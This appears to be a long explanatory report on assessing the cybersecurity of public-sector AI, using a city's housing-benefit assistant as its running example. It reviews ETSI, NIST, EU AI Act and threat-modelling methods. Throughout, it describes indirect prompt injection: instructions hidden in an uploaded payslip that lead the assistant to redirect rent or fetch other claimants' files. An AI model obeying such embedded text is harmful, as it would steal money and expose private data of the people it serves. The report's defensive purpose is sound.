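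Basic security measures are cheap compared with a serious breach. As an invented example, suppose they cost £5,000 a year for each system, or £200,000 for all 40, and a serious breach costs £2 million. The measures pay for themselves if they prevent one serious breach every ten years, which means cutting each system's yearly chance of one by a quarter of a percentage point. The result depends heavily on which measures count as basic. Keeping a log costs little, but hiring outside specialists to attack every system costs a lot, and a city could fairly object to having to do so for its pothole sorter.

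### ETSI's baseline standard

ETSI, a European standards organisation, has written baseline cybersecurity requirements specifically for AI. They began as a voluntary code of practice that the British government published in January 2025 after a consultation. ETSI issued a technical specification based on that work in April 2025 and adopted a revised version as a European Standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, an article from the British trade association techUK, also traces the standard to guidelines on secure AI development from the British and American cybersecurity agencies.

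After the text became a European Standard, national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standard. Organisations have to follow it only if a law, a contract or a customer requires it. The AI Standards Hub, a British programme that helps people find and use AI standards, expects organisations to cite it in procurement and in their requirements for suppliers. For example, a city could write the standard into its contract with the company that sells it a model.

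ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) applies to AI systems intended for deployment, but not to those that academics build only for research. It has no lower limit on risk, so it covers both the pothole sorter and the housing-benefit assistant. The standard has 13 principles across five phases of a system's life, and each principle is divided into numbered provisions. The April 2025 version has 72 trackable items, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*, and the European Standard also has 72.

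In ETSI's documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain at least one "shall", and an organisation must meet those to claim conformance. The other 23 are recommendations.

| Phase | What the principles cover | Provisions | With a "shall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | Staff awareness; designing for security; threats and risks; human responsibility | 26 | 18 |
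| Secure development | Assets; infrastructure; supply chain; documentation; testing | 31 | 22 |
| Secure deployment | Communication with users and others affected | 5 | 4 |
| Secure maintenance | Updates; monitoring | 8 | 3 |
| Secure end of life | Disposal of data and models | 2 | 2 |

Most of ETSI's provisions on design and development are mandatory, compared with three of the eight on maintenance. For example, ETSI recommends but does not require that developers treat a major update as a new version of the model and test its security again. Within the development phase, all six provisions on the supply chain are mandatory, but only two of the six on testing are.

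ETSI assigns most of the work to three kinds of organisation. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators deploy and maintain it, and data custodians control the data. One organisation can be all three. The city bought its model but trained it further on past claims, so by ETSI's definition it is a developer as well as an operator. It therefore shares responsibility for security with the supplier. The city must check the supplier before working with it, assess the risks of the bought model and repeat evaluations on the model before using it. If the model is poorly documented or secured, the city has to justify its choice in writing and add controls to compensate.

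### What it requires on threats and tests

Developers and operators must analyse the threats to their systems and manage the risks, and must do so again whenever somebody adds or changes a setting, at any stage of the system's life. For instance, if the city gives its assistant a new option to message landlords, it must consider how an attacker could use it. ETSI leaves the method of analysis open and only recommends that the analysis cover attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference.

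That list omits prompt injection. ETSI mentions its indirect form in the introduction, among the risks that set AI apart from other software, but does not name it in any of the 72 provisions. Developers and operators must still design a system to withstand "adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure", and a payslip containing hidden instructions is surely an adversarial attack. A competent team would therefore include prompt injection, but a team that works only through the named examples could miss the attack that an assistant reading strangers' documents is most exposed to.

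ETSI requires developers to test the security of every system before release, and operators to test it before deployment with the developer's support. It recommends using independent testers with relevant technical skills and sharing the developer's findings with operators. It does not specify which attacks to try, how many attempts to make or what attack success rate counts as a failure. An organisation can therefore claim to have met the provision after very little testing, although it would be hard to write one list of attacks that suited both an image classifier and an agent with access to payments.

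ETSI also acknowledges that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after organisations apply controls. This is in tension with the requirement that systems withstand adversarial attacks, which nobody could meet if it meant every attack. The sensible reading is that a team must make a serious effort in proportion to the risk, and someone must then judge whether that effort was enough.

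A companion document, TS 104 216, covers conformity assessment, which means checking whether a system meets the standard. ETSI describes it as guidance on evaluating and validating AI systems against EN 304 223. According to techUK, it was still in development in January 2026. A supplier claiming conformity then was relying largely on its own reading of the provisions, and a customer would have needed to see the work supporting the claim.

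### Three provisions applied to the housing-benefit assistant

Under provision 5.1.2-6, developers and operators must give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs for its function, and must assess the risk of those permissions. The assistant needs to read one claimant's file at a time, so the IT department would break the provision if it gave the assistant a login to the whole database because that was easier. If the login is restricted to the current claimant's file and a payslip contains an instruction to fetch other people's files, the assistant may try to fetch them, but the database will not return them.

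The provision helps less with payments, because it removes unnecessary access but doesn't stop anyone from choosing a dangerous function. The city decides what the assistant is for, and if it specifies that the assistant approves payments, permission to approve them is necessary for its function. The city can keep that design and still conform if it has assessed the risk.

Provision 5.2.5-2 requires the city to test the assistant before deployment. One city might run 1,000 genuine payslips through it and scan the web server for known flaws. Another might hire testers to spend a week trying to redirect a rent payment by hiding instructions in tenancy agreements. Both could say they had tested before deployment as part of a security assessment, but only the second would have learned whether a claimant can control the assistant through an uploaded document. ETSI recommends using independent,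 skilled testers, which makes the second kind of test more likely, but the city can decline to do so and still conform.

After launch, provision 5.4.2-1 requires the city to log what the assistant and its users do. Suppose the assistant reads a newly uploaded document and then opens 300 unrelated case files, perhaps through a login that should have been restricted. The log would record this, but provision 5.4.2-2 only recommends analysing logs for anomalies, so the city could conform and still not notice for months. Investigators could then still use the log to identify the 300 claimants to warn.

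A city that follows the standard's three provisions has to restrict a login, run a test and keep a record, whereas the HUDERAF's cybersecurity flags would only direct its team to "security and robustness". But ETSI pays less attention to the people harmed. It requires an operator to explain to users how it uses their data, but only recommends helping users and affected people contain the damage after an attack. A claimant whose rent has gone to a criminal would probably care more about that help than about the explanation.

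### NIST's priorities and control overlays

In the United States, NIST is building on security guidance that many organisations already use. Its Cybersecurity Framework groups the outcomes an organisation should achieve under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, applies the framework to AI. NIST released it as a preliminary draft, numbered IR 8596, on 16 December 2025.

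The profile has three focus areas. "Secure" covers protecting the parts of an AI system, "Defend" covers using AI for cybersecurity, and "Thwart" covers resisting attackers who use AI. Only "Secure" deals directly with the subject of a threat screening question. A city with no AI could still need "Thwart", since criminals can use AI to write convincing emails to its staff.

Mondaq's legal commentary *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* explains that the framework divides its outcomes into subcategories. For each one, the draft gives notes on AI and a proposed priority from 1 (highest) to 3, meant to guide planning. NIST proposes these priorities for organisations in general, so they do not depend on a team's answers about its own system. A city whose assistant pays rent and a city whose AI only translates leaflets start from the same priorities, and each has to adapt them.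 The advantage over a yes-or-no question is that a low priority postpones work without removing it.

NIST took comments on the draft until 30 January 2026 and discussed it at a workshop that month. It planned to release an initial public draft during 2026. It does not seem to have published a final version by late 2026.

A second NIST project is closer to a list of measures. NIST's catalogue SP 800-53 contains security controls, which are specific safeguards such as limits on who can use an account. An overlay adapts a selection of those controls to a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* describes plans for five:

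- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single AI agent
- using several agents together
- security controls for AI developers

NIST renamed the project in October 2026 after an executive order required US agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The new title does not mean that the overlays are for more powerful systems.

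The housing-benefit assistant would fall under at least two of these overlays, since it is built on a language model and acts as an agent. Neither was ready by late 2026. NIST's project page, as updated on 20 October, listed a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline from January 2026 that covers only predictive AI. The city could use the ordinary SP 800-53 controls in the meantime, but would have to work out for itself how they apply to a model that reads strangers' documents.

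The January outline (NIST, 2026) also assumes that an organisation using the overlay already has NIST's "moderate" baseline in place, a set of controls for ordinary information systems, though NIST has invited suggestions for other starting points. This makes technical sense, because special protection for a model is of little use if anyone can log in to the server it runs on. But a small council without the baseline would have a good deal of work to do before the overlay was much help. Here too, somebody has to judge the context before a common list applies, because US agencies choose between low, moderate and high baselines according to how much damage a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability could do.

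### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 turns some of these expectations into law. Article 15 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. A provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name.

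The provider must state the system's accuracy levels and the measures it used in the instructions for use. Robustness in the Act mainly concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies inside the system or in its surroundings, which providers can address with backups and fail-safe plans. This meaning is closer to Leslie and colleagues' than to Vassilev and colleagues'. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into its future inputs.

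Under the Act's cybersecurity requirement, a high-risk system must resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks such as data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidentiality. The measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. The Act sets no maximum rate of successful attacks, and a single limit would be difficult to set in a law that covers both exam marking and medical devices.

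The duty applies to the whole AI system, including its databases, interfaces and ordinary software, because an attacker may come in through any of them. Junklewitz, Hamon and colleagues (2023), of the European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, give this reason in *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, which discusses the draft law. Defences can also be outside the model. For example, a caseworker's check on each change of bank account protects the rent even when the model has followed hidden instructions. Junklewitz and colleagues do not think such defences can make every design safe enough, and they warn that some AI technologies may not be ready for high-risk uses unless other parts of the system make up for their weaknesses.

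Junklewitz and colleagues also conclude that a provider cannot comply with the Act without a cybersecurity risk assessment. The Act states a goal for the whole system, and engineers need the assessment to work out what to do to parts such as the database, the model and the payment link. The provider looks at how the system is built, identifies what could go wrong in each part, and chooses measures that together bring the whole system to an appropriate level of cybersecurity. The researchers want the assessment to combine established cybersecurity practice with controls specific to AI, and to continue throughout the system's life.

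### Sorting systems before the rules apply

Article 15 is a baseline only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, so the Act combines a common standard with screening, based mainly on how a system is used. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding whether people qualify for essential public benefits, but not sorting photographs of potholes. If the city is in the EU, its assistant is therefore very likely covered. This screening is more reliable than the HUDERAF's Question 18 because lawmakers have already decided that benefits decisions matter, so the city does not have to guess whether criminals are interested in the system.

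Classification still requires some judgement, because a provider can argue that a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The provider must document its reasons. Suppose a supplier sells the city a tool that only sorts incoming documents by type and passes them to the assistant. The supplier might reasonably treat this as a narrow task, but a criminal who controls what the tool passes on could influence the payment decision. Classification by use works well for systems whose own decisions could harm people, but it is more likely to miss minor systems that an attacker could use to influence those decisions.

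An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 also postponed the duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties on listed uses, such as benefits, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those on AI in regulated products moved to 2 August 2028. If a city launches its assistant in late 2026, Article 15 will not yet apply to the assistant.

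The technical standards were late, which was one reason for the delay. The Commission had asked two other European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write harmonised standards for the Act, originally by April 2025. Once the Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. The draft standard for cybersecurity is prEN 18282. Until the Commission cites a finished version, providers have to show in some other way that their security is appropriate.

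EN 304 223 doesn't fill that gap. ETSI relates the standard's "developers" and "operators" to the Act's "providers" and "deployers", but no annex maps its provisions to Article 15, and meeting them creates no legal presumption of conformity. A provider could still use the standard to organise its compliance work and collect evidence. By late 2026 it was the only one of these AI baselines available in final form.

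### Whether common rules ignore context

Critics object that uniform requirements suit no system well. The city would spend too much on the pothole sorter, which needs little protection, and might think it had done enough for the assistant, which needs much more. A fixed list also goes out of date, as the absence of prompt injection from ETSI's provisions suggests. And teams tend to stop once they have completed the list.

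Supporters reply that the standards require attention to context. EN 304 223 requires a team to assess security risks before it decides to build a system, and to analyse threats afterwards. Article 15 calls for measures appropriate to the circumstances and risks. NIST's overlays differ by type of system. On this account, the city would do a short analysis for the pothole sorter and a long one for the assistant, and both would meet the same standard.

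The reply is right about what the standards contain, but it gives up some of the original advantage. ETSI has operators choose controls based partly on cost and their own tolerance for risk, so two cities could respond differently to the same weakness, as two departments can under the UK toolkit. If a team wrongly concludes that nobody would attack its system, it can carry the mistake into its risk assessment and choose weak controls, though the mistake has less effect there than it would on a screening form.

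The team can't use that conclusion to skip the remaining security requirements. Even a city that sees no threat to its pothole sorter has to list the sorter's connections, restrict its permissions, test it before launch, log its actions and plan for incidents. These duties don't depend on anyone's guess about attackers, and they address the risk that a thief uses a minor system to reach an important one. In the file store example, listing the connections could be enough to reveal the problem.

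Common requirements also take less work than critics suggest, because an organisation can do much of it once. The city needs one training programme and one policy for reporting vulnerabilities, and it can use the same logging service for many systems. If the remaining work takes four days for each of the 40 systems, that adds 160 days to the 220 that the screening and ten full studies took. The total would be 380 days, less than half the 800 needed to study every system in full. The four days is a guess, and a city that hired independent testers for all 40 systems would spend far more.

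Baseline and screening therefore work better together than alone, and the EU and US schemes already combine them in different ways. But a specialist would not learn from either that the assistant's weak point is the path from an uploaded payslip to the payment system. ETSI requires someone to analyse the threats, but the quality of the result depends on how they do it.

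## Analysing the threats to one particular system

Suppose two cities buy the same AI assistant to help with housing benefit claims. In the first city it can only summarise claims for a caseworker, while in the second it can also approve payments. Both cities would say on a screening form that criminals have a motive to attack, and both could meet the same baseline standard. But if someone hides an instruction in a payslip, the first city gets a misleading summary, while the second may send the payment to a criminal. The difference comes from what each assistant connects to and what it has permission to do, so assessors need to examine the particular system to find it.

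The case for threat analysis is that an attacker has to get from something he can reach to something he wants, and each step depends on a connection or a permission that somebody has set up. A question about motive leaves out this route. A common list can name the methods of attack but not the routes through the city's system, which its writers have never seen. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025), for instance, includes a catalogue of AI risks with the damage, metrics and remedies for each. Any team could use its entries on evasion and poisoning as a reminder of those attacks, but no catalogue could show that the city's upload page leads to its payment system.

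A defender who knows the route can also block it at any step. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, studied incidents around OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human oversight. It drew the attacks as a flow of steps and identified "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on (MITRE, 2026). If several attacks need the same step, one good control there can stop them all.

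### Safety and security terms without their methods

Analysing one system closely helps only if the method suits the problem. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), written for the American security company Trail of Bits, argues that AI researchers have borrowed terms and techniques from safety engineering and cybersecurity without the conditions that make them work.

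In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each part of a machine can fail and use measured failure rates. This suits parts that wear out at random, such as valves, but software fails because of its design, and measuring how often its parts break will not reveal a flaw in how they work together. DREAD is a method for scoring software vulnerabilities that some researchers wanted to adapt to rank the harms of AI. Khlaaf objects that the scores are subjective and that they rate individual vulnerabilities, when the problem may be the design of the whole system.

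The term "red teaming" can mislead a buyer because its meaning changed when AI borrowed it from cybersecurity. In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to find out whether an organisation would detect it and respond, whereas in AI the term has come to mean probing a language model for harmful outputs. A supplier could truthfully tell the city that it had red-teamed its model even if nobody had checked whether anyone would notice an attack. Khlaaf warns that such claims can give people a false sense of safety.

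She also distinguishes safety engineering, which tries to stop a system from harming the world around it, from security analysis, which tries to protect the system from outside harm. Even an excellent threat analysis of the housing-benefit assistant could therefore miss that the specification contains last year's rent ceiling, an error that harms claimants without any attacker.

Her remedy is a hazard analysis of the whole system, within limits that the team sets first. She borrows the operational design domain from automated driving, where it describes the conditions in which a vehicle should work properly, such as a motorway in clear weather. Her version for AI has five headings: the field of use, the people involved, the routes by which data or attacks enter, the protected characteristics of the people affected, and the assets at stake. Assessors consider the headings in combination and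 record each hazard. They rate its severity and likelihood, choose measures against it, and rate it again, repeating the process until they have dealt with every undesirable risk. One of her sample hazards is a skin cancer classifier that is more likely to miss a cancer on darker skin because its training data include too few examples of darker skin. Threat analysis is part of this larger study, since a threat is one kind of hazard.

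Khlaaf's criticism is more convincing than her remedy, which she proposes without testing. She puts estimating likelihood outside the paper's scope, and her ratings come from a table of severity and frequency, so they have the usual faults of a risk matrix. The design domain is still a useful place to start. Before the city can analyse the threats to its assistant, it has to write down which documents the assistant handles, who uses it and what it may access. It couldn't list these details for an assistant bought for "office work".

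### From a drawing to a list of threats

Threat analysts usually start by drawing the system's parts, with arrows for the data that move between them. The city's drawing includes the upload page, the software that runs the assistant, the model, the case database, the payment system and the caseworkers' screens. It should also include parts that a manager might forget, such as the supplier's servers and the store of past claims for retraining. One arrow shows a payslip going from the claimant to the upload page and on to the model. Others show search requests going to the database, case files coming back, and approvals going to the payment system.

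The team then marks the trust boundaries, which are the places where data pass between parts that different people control or that have different permissions. There is an obvious boundary between the public and the upload page, and a less obvious one just after the model. Because a model can't reliably separate a claimant's text from the city's instructions, anything it produces after reading a payslip may be what the claimant wanted it to produce. The database and the payment system should therefore check the assistant's requests as strictly as a form from a stranger. A team that drew the assistant as a trusted internal program would miss this boundary, and would probably also give the assistant a login with broad permissions.

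Next the team lists possible attackers, what each wants and what each can already reach. A claimant may want a larger payment and can upload documents. A criminal gang may want other people's rent and can open a claim. A violent man may want his former partner's new address. A dishonest caseworker already has a login, and someone who breaks into the supplier may reach the model itself. This list is more useful than answering yes to the HUDERAF's Question 18, because it gives each attacker a starting point on the drawing.

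Many teams list the threats using STRIDE, a checklist that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999. Its name comes from the initials of six kinds of threat, and the team considers each kind at every part and arrow of the system diagram.

| STRIDE category | What the attacker does | Example in the housing-benefit system |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretends to be someone else | A criminal logs in with a claimant's stolen password |
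| Tampering | Alters data or software | Someone changes the bank details in a case file |
| Repudiation | Denies an action that no record can prove | A caseworker approves a false claim and nobody can show who did it |
| Information disclosure | Reads something private | A summary includes another claimant's address |
| Denial of service | Stops the system from working | Thousands of junk uploads delay real claims |
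| Elevation of privilege | Gains powers that he should not have | Text in a payslip makes the assistant use its access to payments |

The last row describes prompt injection well, because a claimant who has no permission to release money can write text that gets the assistant, which does have permission, to release it. But STRIDE is much older than language models, and a team that had never heard of prompt injection might leave the row blank.

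MITRE's ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, helps to fill such gaps. Its content comes from real attacks and from demonstrations by researchers and red teams. It groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, such as gaining initial access or stealing data. The techniques include prompt injection, poisoning training data and "cost harvesting", which means running up the victim's bill. According to Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a box-ticking exercise. This is a consultancy's impression of its own work, but it is plausible, because a team can't easily look up an attack that it has no name for.

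ATLAS changes quickly. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), the September 2025 edition had 66 techniques and new material on AI agents. A team that worked from an older copy could have missed techniques that apply directly to an assistant with tools.

### Ranking the threats and choosing controls

The list will usually contain more threats than the budget can cover, so the team has to rank them. For each threat, it can consider how many people could try it, what skill they would need, how far the damage would spread and whether anyone could undo it. Any claimant could hide an instruction in a payslip, and a successful attack could move money at once, so this threat belongs near the top. Poisoning the retraining data ranks lower if staff check the records before retraining.

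Since September 2025, ATLAS has given each technique a maturity level, which offers some evidence for this step. The "feasible" level covers techniques that researchers have shown to work in a research or academic setting. A small council might reasonably rank a feasible technique below one that criminals already use, but dropping it from the list would be a mistake, because an attacker can read the same research.

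When the team chooses controls, it looks for the best place to block each attack route. Suppose a filter on the upload page catches 90 per cent of documents with hidden instructions, and caseworkers spot 90 per cent of the false payments that result from the rest. If the two checks fail independently, one attack in a hundred succeeds. But a criminal who forges a convincing tenancy agreement may fool both, because both rely on the same document. A phone call to the claimant, on a number the city already holds, relies on information that the uploaded document cannot change.

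Finally, the team records what remains. No control removes a threat completely, and a manager who approves the system should know what she is accepting. For the housing-benefit assistant, part of the record might look like this:

| Threat | Property at risk | Control chosen | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in an upload make the assistant approve a payment to a criminal's account | Integrity | The payment system refuses any new account until a caseworker has phoned the claimant | The criminal also controls the claimant's phone, or a caseworker skips the call |
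| Hidden instructions make the assistant fetch other people's files | Confidentiality | The database returns only the file for the open claim | The open file may itself contain details of other people |
| A thief uses the assistant's access key to send approvals directly | Integrity | The payment system accepts the key only from the assistant's own server | The thief may break into that server |
| A flood of junk uploads blocks real claims | Availability | The upload page limits each account, and urgent claims can go to a caseworker | An attacker may use many accounts |
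| False claims get into the data for retraining | Integrity | Staff check the records, and the city keeps the previous model so that it can go back to it | Staff may miss a well-made forgery |

In four of the five rows, the main control is outside the model. This follows from the drawing, because the team cannot rewrite the model it bought but can decide what the database and the payment system will accept from it. The table also gives testers specific things to try. MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) describes software that MITRE is developing to imitate attacks and plans to release publicly. Its first scenarios include prompt injection against organisations' chatbots.

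### Official guides from threats to controls

A team that has found a threat may not know which safeguards deal with it. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a framework from MITRE, has a table for looking them up. It divides a system into four elements: the environment (networks, computers and storage), the AI platform (the software), the model and the data. For each threat, it describes the concern, lists the relevant controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue under each element, and gives the risk that would remain. Most threats also have a reference to ATLAS.

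Their entry on the disclosure of sensitive information fits the housing-benefit assistant closely. It covers attackers who write prompts to make an AI component leak information from its connected data sources. Two of the controls, AC-4 and AC-6, appear under all four elements. AC-4 restricts where information can flow, and AC-6 limits each user or program to the access it needs. For the city, AC-6 would mean a restricted database login for one element and limits on who can alter the model for another. Kressel and colleagues add that a typical AI system also needs monitoring, because it is so complex that a team may not find every path by which information could leak.

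Assessors still need some knowledge of the subject to use the table. In the entry on model poisoning, for example, the text recommends access controls and continual testing, but the columns list only one control, which concerns the supply chain. An assessor who copied out only the control numbers would miss most of the advice. Kressel and colleagues identify 100 controls that AI may affect and supply interview questions to help assessors apply them. They wrote partly for assessors who know ordinary IT and might otherwise overlook threats specific to AI.

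The US Department of Defense (DoD) published a guide for its own AI systems in July 2025 (DoD, 2025). Under the guide, system owners first assess impact by deciding how much confidentiality, integrity and availability matter for the system's mission. Its tables then list threats for each phase of the system's life, drawing heavily on ATLAS, along with controls to consider. The tables mark whether each control applies to the model or to the infrastructure layer, the hardware and software that host it. A city could use the same division to decide which work belongs to its IT department and which to its supplier.

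DoD links threats to controls more loosely than SAFE-AI does. It lists 23 threats to a deployed system, from denial of service to "injection attacks", and gives one paragraph of general measures and one list of controls for all of them, so a reader can't tell which controls are for injection. DoD describes these tables as only a "reasonable starting point", and the controls it assigns to AI models during development include threat modelling, another name for threat analysis.

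DoD's rules on connections and approval are firmer. Each system has an authorisation boundary, which defines what its approval covers. A written agreement must set out how an AI system interacts with anything outside the boundary. For the city, such an agreement might say that the assistant can request a payment but can't add a bank account. No DoD system may operate without approval from a named official. If engineers can't fix a serious weakness, the official must refuse approval or justify in writing why it was granted, with a plan for dealing with the risk.

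### Scenarios from the French cybersecurity agency

France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, takes a broader view in *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), a joint analysis it prepared for the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Agencies from 18 other countries signed the analysis, which starts with what an AI system depends on: computing capacity, models and software libraries, and data. It then groups the attacks specific to AI into poisoning, extraction (recovering confidential data or the model's parameters) and evasion.

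From these parts ANSSI builds five scenarios, most of which join a way in to its consequences:

- An attacker breaks into the computers that host or manage the system.
- An attacker exploits a weakness at a supplier, such as the maker of a software library.
- An attacker uses the connections between the AI system and others, for instance through indirect prompt injection, to steal data or run commands.
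- People rely too much on automation, use AI tools without approval or lose the ability to do the work themselves.
- An attacker corrupts a training database, so that the system gives wrong answers later.

The third scenario describes the payslip attack in general terms, and a team could turn it into a specific threat by naming its own systems. The fourth needs no attacker, which makes it a good supplement to STRIDE. If the city's caseworkers forget how to assess a claim by hand, even a short failure of the assistant could leave families without money for rent.

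ANSSI bases its advice on these scenarios. It advises operators to keep track of every connection to the AI system and check that the system's purpose requires it. It also advises them to match the system's autonomy to the risk analysis and to how critical its actions are, with human approval where necessary. The scenarios are deliberately general, and ANSSI also recommends a dedicated risk analysis for each deployment.

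### Modelling the attacker's choices

All of these methods leave the team to judge how likely an attack is. Camacho, Couce-Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *A Cybersecurity Risk Analysis Framework for Systems with Artificial Intelligence Components*, try to calculate it. They represent a system as linked blocks. Each block has a probability that an attack will enter there and a probability that its defences will fail. If the upload page's defences fail against 10 per cent of attacks, and the payment system's fail against 20 per cent of those that get through, then 2 per cent of attacks reach the money. A computer simulates thousands of attacks in this way and adds up the losses.

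For targeted attacks, they assume that the attacker compares his options and picks the one with the highest expected utility, meaning the average value to him of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities:

Expected utility = P(success) × value of success + P(failure) × value of failure

Suppose that a gang has three options, that failure always costs it £2,000, and that it cares only about money. These figures are invented:

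| Option | Chance of success | Gain if it succeeds | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect rent in this city | 20% | £50,000 | £8,400 |
| Steal this city's case files | 30% | £20,000 | £4,600 |
| Attack another city | 10% | £60,000 | £4,200 |

The gang targets the rent. If the city then starts phoning claimants and this cuts the chance of success to 5 per cent, the expected value falls to £600 and the gang targets the case files instead.

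The city doesn't know the gang's real figures, so Camacho and colleagues treat them as uncertain. The computer draws possible values at random, works out the attacker's best choice, and repeats the process many times. If the gang chooses the city's payments in 3,000 of 10,000 draws, the estimated probability of that choice is 30 per cent. The estimate changes with the defences, so the defender can use it to compare different sets of them.

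They illustrate the method with a simplified version of a real case, in which the owner of a fleet of self-driving rental vehicles wants to improve its cybersecurity. The vehicle's design has three blocks, for perception, location and control, and outsiders can attack only the first two directly. A terrorist group might alter road signs to fool the perception system or jam the GPS signal. A criminal gang might also attack the AI in order to steal data. Both could choose to attack one of two rival companies instead. The owner has 3,400 euros to spend on a choice of three defences, plus basic or advanced insurance. Of the 16 possible packages, 12 are feasible, and these are the best three:

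| Package | Expected loss (euros) | Cost (euros) | Total (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic insurance, hardened AI module, patching and intrusion detection | 22,835 | 2,300 | 25,135 |
| Advanced insurance, hardened AI module, firewall | 43,919 | 2,950 | 46,869 |
| Basic insurance, hardened AI module, firewall | 48,186 | 1,800 | 49,986 |

The first and last packages differ in only one item. Patching and intrusion detection cost 500 euros more than the firewall and reduce the expected loss by about 25,000 euros. The owner could not get that comparison from a risk matrix. With the best package, the loss that the owner has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding in a year also falls from 1.32 million euros to about 60,000 euros.

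These results are only as reliable as the estimates behind them. Camacho and colleagues found that the best package stayed the same when they varied how much the owner dislikes risk, but the guesses about the attackers are more doubtful. Their measure of an AI defence also depends on which attack the testers use. In one example, a program for recognising handwritten digits is 93 per cent accurate with defences and 87 per cent without, so they estimate the chance of failure at 7 and 13 per cent. Those figures are for one standard attack at one strength, and a determined attacker could try another. The model is best for comparing defences and finding out which guesses matter most. Its figure of 60,000 euros is too uncertain to treat as a forecast.

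### Cost, expertise and where to spend them

The main objection to threat analysis is that few organisations can afford it for every system. It also needs people who understand security, AI and the service being analysed. DoD lists seven roles in developing a secure model, from data scientists to lawyers, and a small council may have few of them. A team without such people can still produce a neat diagram and a full table, but the quality of the analysis depends on how many of the real threats the team recognises. Researchers have tested this ability in experiments.

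Camacho and colleagues admit that their approach "demands intensive modelling work". They argue that the values at stake justify the effort, and that organisations could reuse templates because many systems contain similar blocks. The first argument is convincing for a fleet of self-driving vehicles but much less so for a pothole sorter. Templates would help with ordinary parts such as a database, but somebody would still have to work out how this city's parts connect.

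It is better to use screening to choose which systems to analyse in full. ANSSI advises organisations to start by assessing how sensitive the intended use is. The housing-benefit assistant handles rent and private files, so the city would analyse it in full.

Screening can still clear a system that looks harmless but gives an attacker a route to something valuable, as with the pothole sorter. The city can reduce that risk without much work by doing the first steps of a threat analysis for every system. If an engineer spends half a day drawing each system's connections and trust boundaries, all 40 systems will take 20 days. The baseline standard already requires much of the information needed.

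## Arguing a case: turning answers into claims and evidence

The city now has a completed form, a set of baseline measures and a table of threats and controls for its housing-benefit assistant. Suppose a councillor asks how anyone knows that an instruction hidden in a payslip can't redirect a claimant's rent. The project team can show her the control it chose: someone must phone the claimant before any payment to a new account. But if she asks whether the payment system blocks the payment until someone has made that call, the team can't answer, because the table records only what the team decided to do. Supporters of assurance cases would ask the team to state a claim specific enough that it could be proved wrong, attach the evidence for it, and give both to someone outside the project to check.

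A team can satisfy the HUDERAF's question 20 by planning to run stress tests, even if the tests later reveal ten serious flaws. But if the team claims that no uploaded document can change where the rent goes, a single successful attack disproves the claim, and an outsider with access can look for one.

The approach also suits technology that existing standards don't cover well. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, point out that an auditor can check every document a safety standard requires without seeing an explanation of why those documents show the product is safe. This is a problem when the standard's assumptions no longer hold. At the strictest safety level, for example, engineers aim for one failure in every 10,000 to 100,000 uses of a safety function. Machine learning models for common classification tasks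 make one error in every 10 to 1,000 uses, even after careful work. Measures for the model alone are unlikely to close that gap, so the team has to argue from the rest of the system.

Engineers in the nuclear, railway and medical industries have used safety assurance cases for years. Security cases are newer, but carmakers now have to argue for the cybersecurity of their vehicles under the road-vehicle standard ISO 21434, according to *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025).

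### Goals, claims, evidence and objections

The goal of an assurance case is the result the team wants, such as rent reaching the right people. Most goals are too vague to test, so the team breaks them into claims, which are statements about the system or project that could turn out to be false. Evidence is a fact or record that supports a claim, such as a test log.

The team also has to explain why its claims together are enough to establish the goal. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), written for the British defence laboratory Dstl, calls this explanation a side claim. It classes anything a team asserts without support as an assumption, so that a reader can see it and question it.

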